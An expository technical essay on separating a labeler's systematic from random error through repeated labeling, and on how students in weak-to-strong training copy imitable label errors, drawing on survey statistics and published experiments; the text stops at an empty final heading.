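# Separating systematic from random labeler error by asking the same labeler again

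## Two kinds of error in one labeler's answers, and how repeats tell them apart

Most machine-learning classifiers learn from labels, which are answers supplied for each example in a collection. The labeler may be a person paid to read and sort texts, a small model, or a language model that grades another model's output. The model that learns from the labels, called the student, is trained to give such answers on new examples. Ordinarily the labeler is better at the task than the student, but in weak-to-strong training a more capable student learns from a less capable labeler. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this arrangement as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the performance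 gap between that labeler and a GPT-4 trained on true answers. A student can therefore outperform its labeler, but they point out that it can also simply learn to imitate the labeler, including its errors.

Suppose two labelers each get 80% of items right. The first makes occasional mistakes on any item, while the second has a fixed misconception and gets the same fifth of the items wrong every time. A student can learn the pattern in the second labeler's errors, but the first labeler's errors have no pattern to learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a small numerical example of how misleading equal accuracy can be. The labelers in its two scenarios have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other, entirely because of whether the labelers' large errors are of a kind the student can represent. We can learn much about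 which kind of error a labeler makes by asking it the same questions again.

Systematic error is the part of a labeler's error that returns whenever the same question comes up again. Random error, also called stochastic error, is the part that varies from one asking to the next. Both terms come from measurement science. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or changes predictably when someone repeats a measurement, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. The reference point for systematic error is the true value or an accepted standard, while for random error it is the average of infinitely many repeats. Asking the same labeler again can approximate that average, but it does not supply a true value.

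IUPAC, the international chemists' union, calls the counterpart for categories *systematic examination error*. In its example, the right category is B and there are two rounds of 29 examinations. The wrong answers C and E appear in both rounds and count as systematic, while D appears only in the first.

The word "systematic" also has a narrower meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) contrasts random error with errors that push the labels in a consistent direction, as when a model scores everything too high. Here, an error is systematic if it recurs, even if the labeler's errors have no consistent direction. For example, a labeler that marks item 7 too high and item 12 too low every time makes two systematic errors but has no overall slant.

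### One chance of error per item

Suppose each label is either yes or no, scored 1 or 0. For each item, let *p* be the chance that the labeler gets it wrong on any one asking. *p* can differ between items. It is 0 if the labeler is always right, 1 if it is always wrong, and between 0 and 1 if its answer varies.

The error rate is the average of *p* over the items.

For the squared bias, imagine asking about one item a great many times and averaging the 1s and 0s. If the true answer is yes, the average comes out at 1 − *p*. If the true answer is no, it comes out at *p*. Either way it misses the truth by *p*, and the square of the miss is *p*². The single answers scatter around that average, and a quantity that takes one of two values, 0 or 1, with chances *p* and 1 − *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The two pieces add up with nothing left over:

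*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

The error rate equals squared bias plus variance, each averaged over items. This is the usual decomposition of squared error, and it applies here because each answer's error is 0 or 1, which squaring leaves unchanged.

Now ask twice, independently. The two answers differ if the first is wrong and the second right, which has chance *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way round, which has the same chance. So the expected disagreement is the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*), exactly twice the variance. Turned around:

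variance = half the disagreement between two askings

squared bias = error rate − half the disagreement

The first of these lines contains no true labels. One can measure the variance of a labeler without knowing a single right answer.

Survey statisticians have used repeat interviews this way since 1964, when Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker published what became known as the US Census Bureau model. *Simple Response Variance*, a 2004 lecture by Biemer, retells their argument. In the model, each respondent has their own chance *P* of answering "yes", and each interview is an independent draw. The average of *P*(1 − *P*) is called the "simple response variance", and half the share of people who change their answer in a second interview estimates it. *P* is the chance of a yes, while *p* is the chance of an error, but *P* equals either *p* or 1 − *p* depending on the true answer, so *P*(1 − *P*)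 equals *p*(1 − *p*). The model does not require a true answer to exist.

Asking twice also gives the error repetition rate, the share of errors that the labeler makes again on a second asking. The chance of getting an item wrong both times is *p*², so the rate is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. That ratio is also squared bias over error rate, so the error repetition rate equals the squared-bias share of the error. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask a fixed language model each question at least 30 times and compute the share of its error that comes from variance, which they call "error-incoherence". For yes/no labels and squared error, that share is one minus the error repetition rate.

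The variance and the error rate can be estimated from different items. Suppose a team asks a labeler 1,000 questions twice, and 178 labels change. This gives a variance of 0.089 without checking whether any answer is correct. The team then compares the labeler's first answers on 200 randomly chosen items with anchor labels, which are true labels established for a small set of items, and finds 40 errors. The error rate is 0.20, so the squared bias is 0.20 − 0.089 = 0.111, and about 56% of the errors would recur if the labeler answered again. Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the random selection of the 200 checked items, which gives the error rate a standard error of about 0.03, compared with 0.006 for the variance.

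### Three labelers, all 80% accurate

Labeler A has a 0.2 chance of error on every item. Labeler B is always wrong on one fifth of the items and always right on the rest. Labeler C is always wrong on a tenth of the items and has a 1/9 chance of error on each of the rest, so each part contributes 0.1 to its error rate. Its average *p*² is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/81, or 0.111, so it is the labeler in the 1,000-question example.

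| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Squared bias | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.111 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0 | 0.089 |
| Repeat agreement | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Error repetition rate | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Repeat agreement is the share of items that get the same label both times, or one minus the disagreement. Later literature often converts it into a coefficient that corrects for chance. B has the highest repeat agreement of the three labelers, so it looks the most dependable, but all of its error is systematic.

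A and B are the two extremes. For a given error rate, the average of *p*² is smallest when *p* is the same on every item and largest when *p* is either 0 or 1 on each item. If the askings are independent, a labeler with 80% accuracy therefore cannot, in the long run, have a repeat agreement below 0.68 or an error repetition rate below 0.20. A lower figure on a large sample means that something went wrong with the second asking.

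*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to split the variance of a language model's test scores into variance within questions, from sampling the same question again, and variance between questions. For right-or-wrong scores, all three labelers have a total variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so a table of accuracies with ordinary error bars would show the same values for each. A's variance is entirely within questions and B's is entirely between them, while C has 0.089 within and 0.071 between.

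What the difference means in practice is easiest to see if one asks each question many times and keeps the majority answer. These are the error rates after the vote:

| Askings per item | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20.0% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20.0% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Fang and colleagues recommend this procedure to researchers who annotate texts with language models, because a vote smooths out random fluctuation. It works very well for A. For B, it costs several times as much and doesn't reduce the error. C's error falls quickly, then levels off at 10%.

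Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose a labeler errs with chance 0.6 on a third of the items and never errs on the rest. Its accuracy is again 80%, its repeat agreement is 0.84 and its error repetition rate is 0.60, so it is hard to distinguish from C after two askings. But on that third of the items the wrong answer is more frequent, so with enough askings the vote gets all of them wrong and accuracy falls from 80% to 67%. Two askings determine only the averages of *p* and *p*², while the outcome of a vote depends on how many items have a *p* above one half, which takes more askings to find out.

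### Why A has some bias although its main answer is always right

The tables seem to contradict each other on labeler A. When A is asked enough times, its majority answer is correct on every item, yet its squared bias is 0.04 rather than zero.

"Bias" has two definitions, which Domingos derives from one principle in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*. They were written for a learning algorithm that produces a different model from each training set, but they also apply to a labeler that gives different answers when asked again. The main prediction is the value with the lowest average loss when compared with all the predictions, and the bias is the loss of that main prediction. If loss means squared error, the main prediction is the mean of the answers. If loss means simply right or wrong, it is the most frequent answer, or main answer for short. On an item whose true label is yes, counted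 as 1, A's mean answer is 0.8, which misses by 0.2 and gives a squared bias of 0.04. A's main answer is yes, which is correct, so under the second definition the bias is 0.

The squared-error version counts errors that repeat by chance. A gets 4% of items wrong twice in a row although it has no settled wrong opinion about any of them. At an error rate of 0.20, purely random error produces an error repetition rate of 0.20, and only the excess over the error rate shows that some items are more error-prone than others.

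By the main-answer definition, the bias is 0 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.10 for C. These are the error rates that remain after a vote over unlimited repeats, which is a good reason to favor the definition, but it has two drawbacks.

With right-or-wrong scoring, bias and variance do not always add up to the error. When the main answer is right, every departure from it is an error, so error equals bias plus variance. When the main answer to a yes/no question is wrong, every departure from it is correct, so error equals bias minus variance. For example, an item with *p* = 0.6 has a bias of 1, a variance of 0.4 and an error of 0.6. Because the sign changes from item to item, averages of the two terms over a dataset do not sum to the error rate. Hägele and colleagues therefore report right-or-wrong bias and variance without computing a variance share from them. Kohavi and Wolpert proposed their decomposition,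 in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, partly to avoid the negative variances that earlier proposals for misclassification could produce.

The other drawback is that establishing the main answer on a wavering item takes many askings. A labeler with *p* = 0.45 has a correct main answer, but the majority of five askings will still be wrong about 41% of the time. The squared-error version needs only two askings per item, provided one computes it properly. Kohavi and Wolpert warn that plugging observed frequencies into the formulas gives biased estimates, and with few askings the bias is large. Squaring the observed share of wrong answers overshoots *p*² by *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* on average, where *n* is the number of askings. For A, whose *p*² is 0.04, this gives an average of 0.12 with two askings and 0.045 with 30. Counting the items the labeler gets wrong on both of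 two separate askings avoids this bias.

With more than two categories, a labeler can be wrong twice in different ways. The rule "error rate minus half the disagreement" still gives the squared bias if one sums the squared error over the categories and halves it. But the squared bias is then midway between the chance of being wrong twice and the chance of giving the *same* wrong answer twice. Take a labeler that is never right about an item and wavers evenly between two wrong categories. Its error rate is 1, two askings disagree half the time, and its squared bias is 0.75. One could reasonably call the remaining 0.25 random or systematic, because the labeler's answer varies but is always wrong. Anyone who reports an error repetition rate on such labels should say whether it counts any second wrong answer or only the same wrong answer.

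### What one labeler's repeats leave joined together

So far *p* has been a bare number. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a form of measurement and ask what goes into it. For labeler *i*, item *j* and asking *t* they write

*Y\*ᵢⱼₜ* = *μⱼ* + *βⱼ* + *ρᵢ* + *σᵢⱼₜ*

Here *μ* is the true label, *β* is the difficulty of the item, *ρ* is a lasting tendency of the labeler, and *σ* is situational noise such as tiredness or distraction. The sum is the labeler's propensity, on a hidden continuous scale, to give the correct label. A link function such as the logistic curve turns this propensity into a probability, which is 1 − *p* when averaged over the situational noise.

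Their examples come from fact-checking. One labeler marks the claim that vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures as true both times, and another marks it false both times. The two differ in medical knowledge, which falls under *ρ*. A labeler who accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth the first time and denies it the second shows *σ*. Difficulty is a property of the item, as with the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which can be read to mean that either the bird or the cage can talk.

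When one labeler answers the same item twice, the true label, the item's difficulty and the labeler's tendency are the same both times. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels them and leaves only the difference between the two situational terms, which is all that repeats from a single labeler can isolate. They can't distinguish an error caused by a confusing item from one caused by a gap in the labeler's knowledge, because both recur. Separating those two requires other labelers on the same items. The item is hard if most of them get it wrong, while the problem is the labeler if one person gets many items wrong that the others get right.

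Adding more labelers cannot replace repeats, however. For tasks such as judging offensiveness, Chew and colleagues add another stable term, *δᵢⱼ*, for how one labeler reads one particular item. A single answer from each of fifty people cannot separate this term from situational noise, because both appear as one person deviating on one item. Asking the same person again can separate them, because only the stable reading recurs.

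The cancellation is exact on the hidden scale but not in the labels themselves. On the logistic curve, a propensity of 2 means an 88% chance of a correct label, and two askings then disagree 21% of the time. At a propensity of 4, the chance is 98% and disagreement falls to about 3.5%. Disagreement can fall this way without the labeler becoming more attentive, because the item is further from the point where both labels are equally likely. Repeat agreement is therefore weak evidence of which of two labelers is steadier if they worked on items of different difficulty.

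Chew and colleagues fitted the model to VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second follows from the first. Two months later the same four assessed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Taking the consensus label as the truth, Chew and colleagues estimated standard deviations on the log-odds scale of 0.74 across items, 0.30 across labelers and 0.22 across trials, so most of the modeled variation lay in the items. The trial figure is the least trustworthy, because the second round asked for verdicts on existing labels rather than fresh labels, and because the figure excludes the scatter added when a label is drawn from its probability. Chew and colleagues also caution that the terms can be hard to separate when there are few labelers or few repeats.

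If we treat the consensus as the truth, we can't distinguish an error that nearly everyone makes from the right answer, because difficulty and true label are both properties of the item. The same problem arises with a single labeler, because a perfect labeler would have the same repeat agreement as B, 1.00. We need anchor labels to distinguish consistent errors from correct answers.

Li and Cai prove a sharper version for choosing a labeler. They construct two possible worlds in which each of two labelers gives the same outputs, but the true answers in one world are the negatives of those in the other. A student trained on the first labeler's outputs has a squared error 1 higher than that labeler's in one world and 3 lower in the other. The best weights for combining the two labelers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other. These labelers are fixed functions, so asking them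 again would produce the same answers. Without true labels, no procedure for predicting whether the student will beat its labeler can guarantee better than a coin toss in both worlds. In their setting, a modest number of anchors is enough to supply the missing information, because it consists of a few averages rather than all the true answers.

The anchors have to resemble the rest of the items. If a team draws them from easy items that experts could agree on quickly, its estimates of the error rate and the squared bias will be too low.

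### Conditions on the second asking

Everything above assumes that the probability of two errors in a row is *p*², which is true only if the two askings are independent. But people remember their earlier answers. Suppose labeler A recalls and repeats half of its answers. Disagreement drops from 0.32 to 0.16, the estimated variance from 0.16 to 0.08, and the error repetition rate rises from 0.20 to 0.60. Labeler A makes only random errors but now looks like C. In the general formula of Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker, as Biemer gives it, the expected disagreement is 2 × variance × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the errors of the two askings. That correlation is usually positive, so repeats usually make random error look smaller and systematic error look larger than they are. Biemer reports that the assumptions behind the simple formula are "seldom satisfied in practice".

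Ghosh (2011), in *Reinterview*, proposes asking respondents whether they remember their first answer and estimating the variance only from those who do not. This helps if people report their memory correctly and if those who forgot are otherwise like those who remember. The second condition may not hold, because people probably remember best the questions they found easy or striking. Wang notes that a person cannot completely forget an earlier thought, but a language model can give independent answers to the same question. A fresh context with no trace of the first answer is enough.

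The labeler must also stay the same between askings. If *p* changes, the square of the change adds to the disagreement and is mistaken for variance. If labeler B learned from its mistakes and answered everything correctly the second time, 20% of its labels would change and the formula would give a variance of 0.10, even though its answers had no randomness either time. Surveys have this problem when the second interview uses a shorter questionnaire or more experienced interviewers. With language models, the change may be hidden, since a provider can alter a model without changing its name, as Fang and colleagues warn.

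Finally, the researcher has to decide what may vary between askings. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the random choice of words, which the sampling temperature controls. With sampling switched off, almost any model will show a repeat agreement near 1.00 and resemble B. Wang lists other candidates, including the prompt format and the method of extracting the answer. On their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues draw ten different sets of worked examples to place before the question and take three samples with each set, 30 in all.

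These choices affect which errors count as systematic and which count as random. Suppose a grader favors whichever answer comes first. If the order is fixed, it makes the same mistakes every time and they count as systematic, but if the order is shuffled, many of those mistakes vary between repeats and count as random. Both results are valid, but they measure different things. For someone about to train a student, the relevant repeats vary the same things the labeling run will vary. If every training label will come from one prompt with one fixed order, shuffling the order during the test would make the labeler's errors look more random than they will be in the student's training data.

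## Students trained on labels of equal accuracy with different errors

In an appendix to their December 2023 weak-to-strong study, Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error a labeler makes affects the student. They held the labeler's accuracy fixed, changed which items it got wrong, and trained a student on each version of the labels. The appendix is short and most of the label errors are artificial, but it isolates this effect better than the study's main experiments do.

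### Performance gap recovered

The study scores a student by its performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares three accuracies: the labeler's, the student's after training on the labeler's labels, and the same student model's after training on true labels (the ceiling).

PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

A PGR of 1 means the student does as well with the labeler's labels as with true labels, and a PGR of 0 means it does no better than the labeler. In one image experiment, the labeler was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with an accuracy of 56.6%. A student built on the features of a newer vision model reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with true labels, so it recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, for a PGR of 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels, for a PGR of only 41.5%. PGR is awkward for comparing students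 because the more accurate one can score lower, as it did here. It works well when the student and the labeler's accuracy are both fixed, because then only differences in the labeler's errors can change it.

GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap across 22 language datasets (a PGR of about 50%), but only about 10% of it when the task was to predict which of several chatbot replies people had preferred. Burns and colleagues suggest that PGR depends largely on how easily a student can imitate the labeler's errors, and they test this in the appendix.

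### Linear students on science questions

The first test uses SciQ, a set of science questions, converted into yes/no items. A mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family turned each item into a long list of numbers, called features. Every labeler and every student was a linear classifier on those features, but a labeler could use only the first few and its student could use more. The student could therefore reproduce the labeler exactly by giving the extra features zero weight. The labelers learned from true answers on 10,000 items and then labeled another 13,000 for the students.

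These students barely improved on their labelers. On test items they also agreed with the labeler much more often than the labeler was right, which is a sign of copying. If a labeler is right on 80% of items and the student agrees with it on 88%, the student must repeat the labeler's errors on at least 8% of items, or 40% of those errors. Burns and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the limited data and to a mild penalty on large weights during training.

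For comparison, they flipped some of the true labels at random until the accuracy matched that of each labeler. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. When a fifth of labels are wrong at random, about four fifths of the labels in any large group of similar items are still right, so the rule that fits the labels best is the correct one. More data therefore helps the student, but if the student can imitate the labeler, more data only makes it copy the labeler more exactly. Random flips at a rate of 20% do shrink the average difference between yes-items and no-items to 60% of its size, so a linear student needs very roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels to measure that difference equally well.

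In the last version, they combined both kinds of error. They took a labeler that used 300 features and randomly flipped varying numbers of its labels. The students were about as accurate as the labeler had been before the flips.

An idealized case shows why. Suppose the labels are always 80% accurate, the student could learn the task perfectly from true labels, and it has all the data it needs:

| Errors in the labels | Student's accuracy | Student's agreement with new labels of the same kind |
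| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitable errors only | 80% | 100% |
| Random flips only | 100% | 80% |
| Imitable errors on 10% of items, then random flips of 12.5% of all labels | 90% | 87.5% |

The last row resembles labeler C after a vote because training and voting have a similar effect here. A vote pools many answers to one item, while the student pools single answers to many similar items, and both remove the random flips and keep the errors a student can imitate. A student with enough data therefore already does part of the averaging that someone might pay for repeated labels to get.

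### Six sets of errors at one error rate

The second test returns to the language datasets and to ordinary training of the whole student model. One set of labels came from a weak model, as in the main study. For the other five, Burns and colleagues started from true labels and flipped enough of them to match the weak model's error rate. They flipped:

- random items
- the items with the longest prompts
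- the items with the shortest prompts
- the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the items on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

A student can copy the errors on the longest prompts with one crude rule that reverses its answer whenever the text is long. In the last set, the wrong labels contradict the student's answers on the examples where those answers are best supported.

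PGR differed widely between the six sets, much as in Li and Cai's numerical example. The training curves are at least as informative as the final scores. With the weak model's errors, the student often got better at the task at first, then got worse as it learned the labeler's mistakes. With the longest-prompt errors, this decline began much sooner. With random flips, the student often kept improving until the end of training.

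That second phase also appears in the main experiments. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point, as judged by the true test answers, raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping based on agreement with the weak labels gained only about a third as much. On the chat preference data, students far stronger than their labeler started to get worse well before they had seen every training item once. Since each item was new to them, they were learning a pattern in the errors that carried over to other items rather than memorizing individual wrong labels.

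Burns and colleagues describe stopping training at the best moment as cheating, because it uses the test answers. A team with a separate set of anchor labels could legitimately do something similar, but Burns and colleagues did not test how many anchors this would take.

They did find that the student's internal features contain better information than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, they used true labels to train a linear classifier on those features. The classifier was 72% accurate when fitted before any training of the student on the tasks, and 78% accurate when fitted after the student was trained on weak labels. Fully training the student on true labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the features, even though the student's own accuracy was noticeably below 78%.

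### Writing the label into the prompt

In the six-way comparison, the wrong labels fall on different items in each set, so the sets differ in more than how easy they are to copy. The last experiment in the appendix avoids this. Burns and colleagues added "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every prompt, according to the weak model's label, and then asked the student what it thought. The labels, including the errors, are the same as before, but the student can now fit them just by reading them in the prompt.

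The experiment used two training methods. Plain training rewards the student only for matching the labels. The other method adds a confidence loss, which also rewards the student for confidence in its current answer. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, shows that this amounts to training on a blend of the label and the student's own answer rounded to yes or no. When the student confidently disagrees with a label, training therefore pushes it less strongly toward that label.

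| | Original prompts | Label written into the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With plain training, the student gained essentially nothing over its labeler. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks but did little on most, which is why its average has such a wide margin. The setting is extreme, since no real labeler's opinion comes attached to every question. But it shows that a student can lose nearly all its advantage even when the labeler's error rate and the items it gets wrong stay the same.

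### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the labeler's errors consistently less than smaller ones did, even though larger students can represent more complicated patterns. The trend was especially strong when agreement was measured on only the items that the labeler got wrong. They tentatively suggest that a pretrained model has trouble fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model, at least with limited training data.

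This trend is encouraging, but part of it may have nothing to do with copying. Some of the shared errors must be on hard items that a small student would have missed anyway, and larger students miss fewer of those. In the same study, however, PGR on chess puzzles fell as the student grew, and the late loss of accuracy on the preference data appeared when the student was much stronger than the labeler. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) likewise finds, with three families of language models on two mathematics benchmarks, that strong students overfit their labelers' wrong answers. These findings can all be true, because a large student may copy fewer errors than a small one and still lose more compared with what it could have achieved.

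Burns and colleagues raise the more serious doubt about their own results. Pretraining doesn't teach a large model to predict a small model's mistakes, but it does include enormous amounts of human writing, and future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If people label their training data, human errors may be easy to copy, as the label in the prompt was. Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may therefore look better than results from human labelers and superhuman students would. The size trend is evidence about small models as labelers, and it would be a mistake to extend it to people without a test.

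### No labeler was asked twice

To create the "random" errors in these experiments, Burns and colleagues drew each flip once and then kept the label fixed. If labeler B's fixed errors had no pattern, a student that sees one label per item would get the same kind of dataset from B as from labeler A, which errs by chance.

The weak models had no random error. On the language tasks, the students learned from the weak model's probabilities, which are the same each time, and on chess they learned from its moves at a sampling temperature of zero. The weak model and the longest-prompt labeler would therefore both have a repeat agreement of 1.00, yet students picked up their errors at very different speeds.

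The study therefore varied how well one can predict an error from the item. An error that appears on some askings but not others should behave like the random flips, as long as the right answer stays more frequent. An error that returns every time may or may not have a pattern that a student can learn. The experiments are good evidence that random error does limited harm when there is plenty of data. They also show that systematic error can do large harm, depending on how predictable the error is from the item, which asking the same labeler again doesn't measure.

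### Later studies

A literature search in December 2026 found no replication of the appendix, but the main finding has more support. EleutherAI trained a student with 8 billion parameters on labels from a model with half a billion, and PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21, which is too few to be statistically convincing, although the original study also found little benefit at these model sizes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the training with 12 pairs of open models and tested whether similarity between labeler and student predicts the gain.

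Removing suspicious labels has given poor results. EleutherAI dropped the tenth of the items whose labels disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the student's features, and did worse than with ordinary training. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* gives one reason filtering can hurt the student even when it removes only wrong labels. The remaining questions are less useful, and the student then does badly on hard ones.

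In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of AI agents search for training methods that would maximize PGR. On chat preferences, the best earlier method that people had tuned by hand reached 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how the labeler's error rate depends on features of each item, such as the labeler's confidence and whether the untrained student agrees, and then infers which label is probably true. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They attribute this to the weak signal from the untrained student, so the result is little evidence about how well one can model a labeler's errors in general.

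All of these labelers are models. The ideal experiment would ask human labelers the same questions again, split their errors into random and systematic parts, and train students on each part. The same search found no study that does all three.

The closest study with human labelers is *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025). Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, with one to two minutes per answer, and the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter student on the results. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps. When workers later compared the human answers with the student's, they chose the student's with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions. Ye and colleagues expect errors in settings like theirs to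 be mostly systematic, the result of faulty reasoning or social bias, but they also describe the time limit as a way of creating noise. Asking the workers again could have shown which kind of error was more common, because a worker who had only been rushed might explain random forests correctly the second time, while one who had never heard of them would not.

Two other studies did ask the same people again. In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, annotators labeled images of amyloid deposits and relabeled some of them six months later. Experts gave the same label more than 90% of the time and novices more than 88%. The study also trained models on annotators' labels, but self-agreement alone does not show how much of the error was systematic. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, proposes using one person's repeated readings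 as training data. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the whole task twice, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were far more consistent than the labels. However, such a task has no true labels, and Shvets did not train a student.

### Evaluators who trust the AI they are checking

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, provide an example of human error that a student might easily copy. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, though the exact figure was 75%. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability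 for each answer.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the study, which offered $15 for each correct answer. Participants moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones, so they did respond to the errors somewhat. But Recchia and colleagues think people took any confirmation of a detail in the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion.

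Average accuracy was 73% among participants who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 and 74% among those who did not. Ten others who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, but their scores varied more. They ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points in the two assisted groups. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but this pattern is what one would expect if assisted participants mostly followed GPT-4 and so made many of their errors on the same questions, in which case a vote among them would correct few of those errors.

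Nobody answered a question twice under the same conditions, so the study does not measure systematic error directly. The error is arguably systematic because its cause lasts, and anyone who sees the same wrong answer again will be similarly inclined to accept it. A student trained on such judgments could predict many of them without any knowledge of surgery or law, by predicting what GPT-4 would answer. This should be easy if the student is a later version of the model that people were checking.

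An earlier experiment in the same work shows that the procedure can change which errors people make. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a chatbot about four problems each, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but those who did so were more often right on the questions the model got wrong.

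## Which of the labeler's errors a student absorbs: the theory

Suppose we group training items that the student cannot tell apart or treats alike. The student has to give the same answer to every item in a group, even when some are labeled yes and others no. If 70% of the labels in a group are yes, predicting a 70% chance of yes minimizes the average loss, whether the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. With enough data and capacity, the student's top choice in each group is therefore the most frequent label there.

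If the labeler's chance of error, *p*, is the same for every item in a group, the student learns the labeler's most frequent answer for that group, which is the answer a vote over unlimited repeats would give. Labeler A's student is therefore always right. If the stable errors of labelers B and C form groups of their own, B's student is 80% accurate and C's is 90% accurate.

If B's errors are instead scattered among similar items that it gets right, its student is right everywhere, just like A's. Only the average of *p* within the group matters, and the student gets the group right if that average is below one half.

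Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this contrast by simulating different kinds of disagreement between annotators. Machine learning could tolerate low agreement as long as the disagreement looked like random noise, but it learned patterned disagreement as if it were real. They warn that such patterns also make performance figures look better than they are. For example, if each student is tested on labels from its own labeler, B's student can score 100% and A's student only 80%, even though A's student is the one that makes no mistakes.

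### Too few labels, memorized labels and frequent errors

The most frequent label can be right even when most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one. Test accuracy stayed above 90%. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, about 89% of all labels are wrong, but the right digit gets about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit gets about 10.

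When one label is only slightly more common than the others, it takes a lot of data to detect the difference. Rolnick and colleagues found that the dataset had to grow as the share of correct labels fell. For yes/no labels with an error chance of 0.2, the majority of 25 labels is wrong in fewer than one group in 1,000. With an error chance of 0.45, the majority of 101 labels is still wrong about 16% of the time.

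A student with a lot of capacity may also treat each training item as its own group and memorize the item's label. For example, a student might answer every new question by copying the label of the most similar training item. Trained on A's labels, it would be only 80% accurate no matter how many labels it had, because it never pools them.

More data makes a student less accurate on items that the labeler gets wrong more often than right. In the earlier voting example, the labeler has a 0.6 chance of error on a third of the items. A student that can recognize those items will get them all wrong, as the vote did.

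### Repeatable errors and predictable errors

An error is repeatable if it returns when someone asks the labeler again. It is predictable if the student can learn from other items where it will occur. An error can have either property without the other:

| | Predictable from the item | Not predictable from the item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Repeatable** | A grader marks every long answer correct. The student learns to do the same. | An annotator misremembers a few unrelated dates. The student has nothing to carry over to other questions. |
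| **Not repeatable** | An annotator guesses whenever a sentence contains a double negative. The student becomes less sure about such sentences, and gets them wrong if most of the guesses are wrong. | An annotator occasionally presses the wrong key. Correct labels on similar items outweigh the slips. |

Repeated labeling measures the first property, but the harm to the student depends on both. The annotator with the misremembered dates would look as bad on a repeat test as the grader that favors long answers, but would do a student much less harm. The student might memorize the wrong dates, but its answers about other dates would not get worse.

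Whether an error is predictable also depends on the student. If the annotator learned those dates from an outdated textbook, a student that has also learned from it could predict which other dates the annotator would get wrong. A stable error that is harmless with a weaker student can therefore be harmful with a more capable one, even though the labeler's repeat agreement is the same.

Even without true labels, one can learn something about how predictable a labeler's answers are by testing how well a trained student predicts them on new items. If the labeler's answers repeat perfectly but the student reproduces only 80% of them, the other 20% follow no pattern that this student has learned. They could be errors with no pattern or correct answers that are too hard for the student.

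### Misfit

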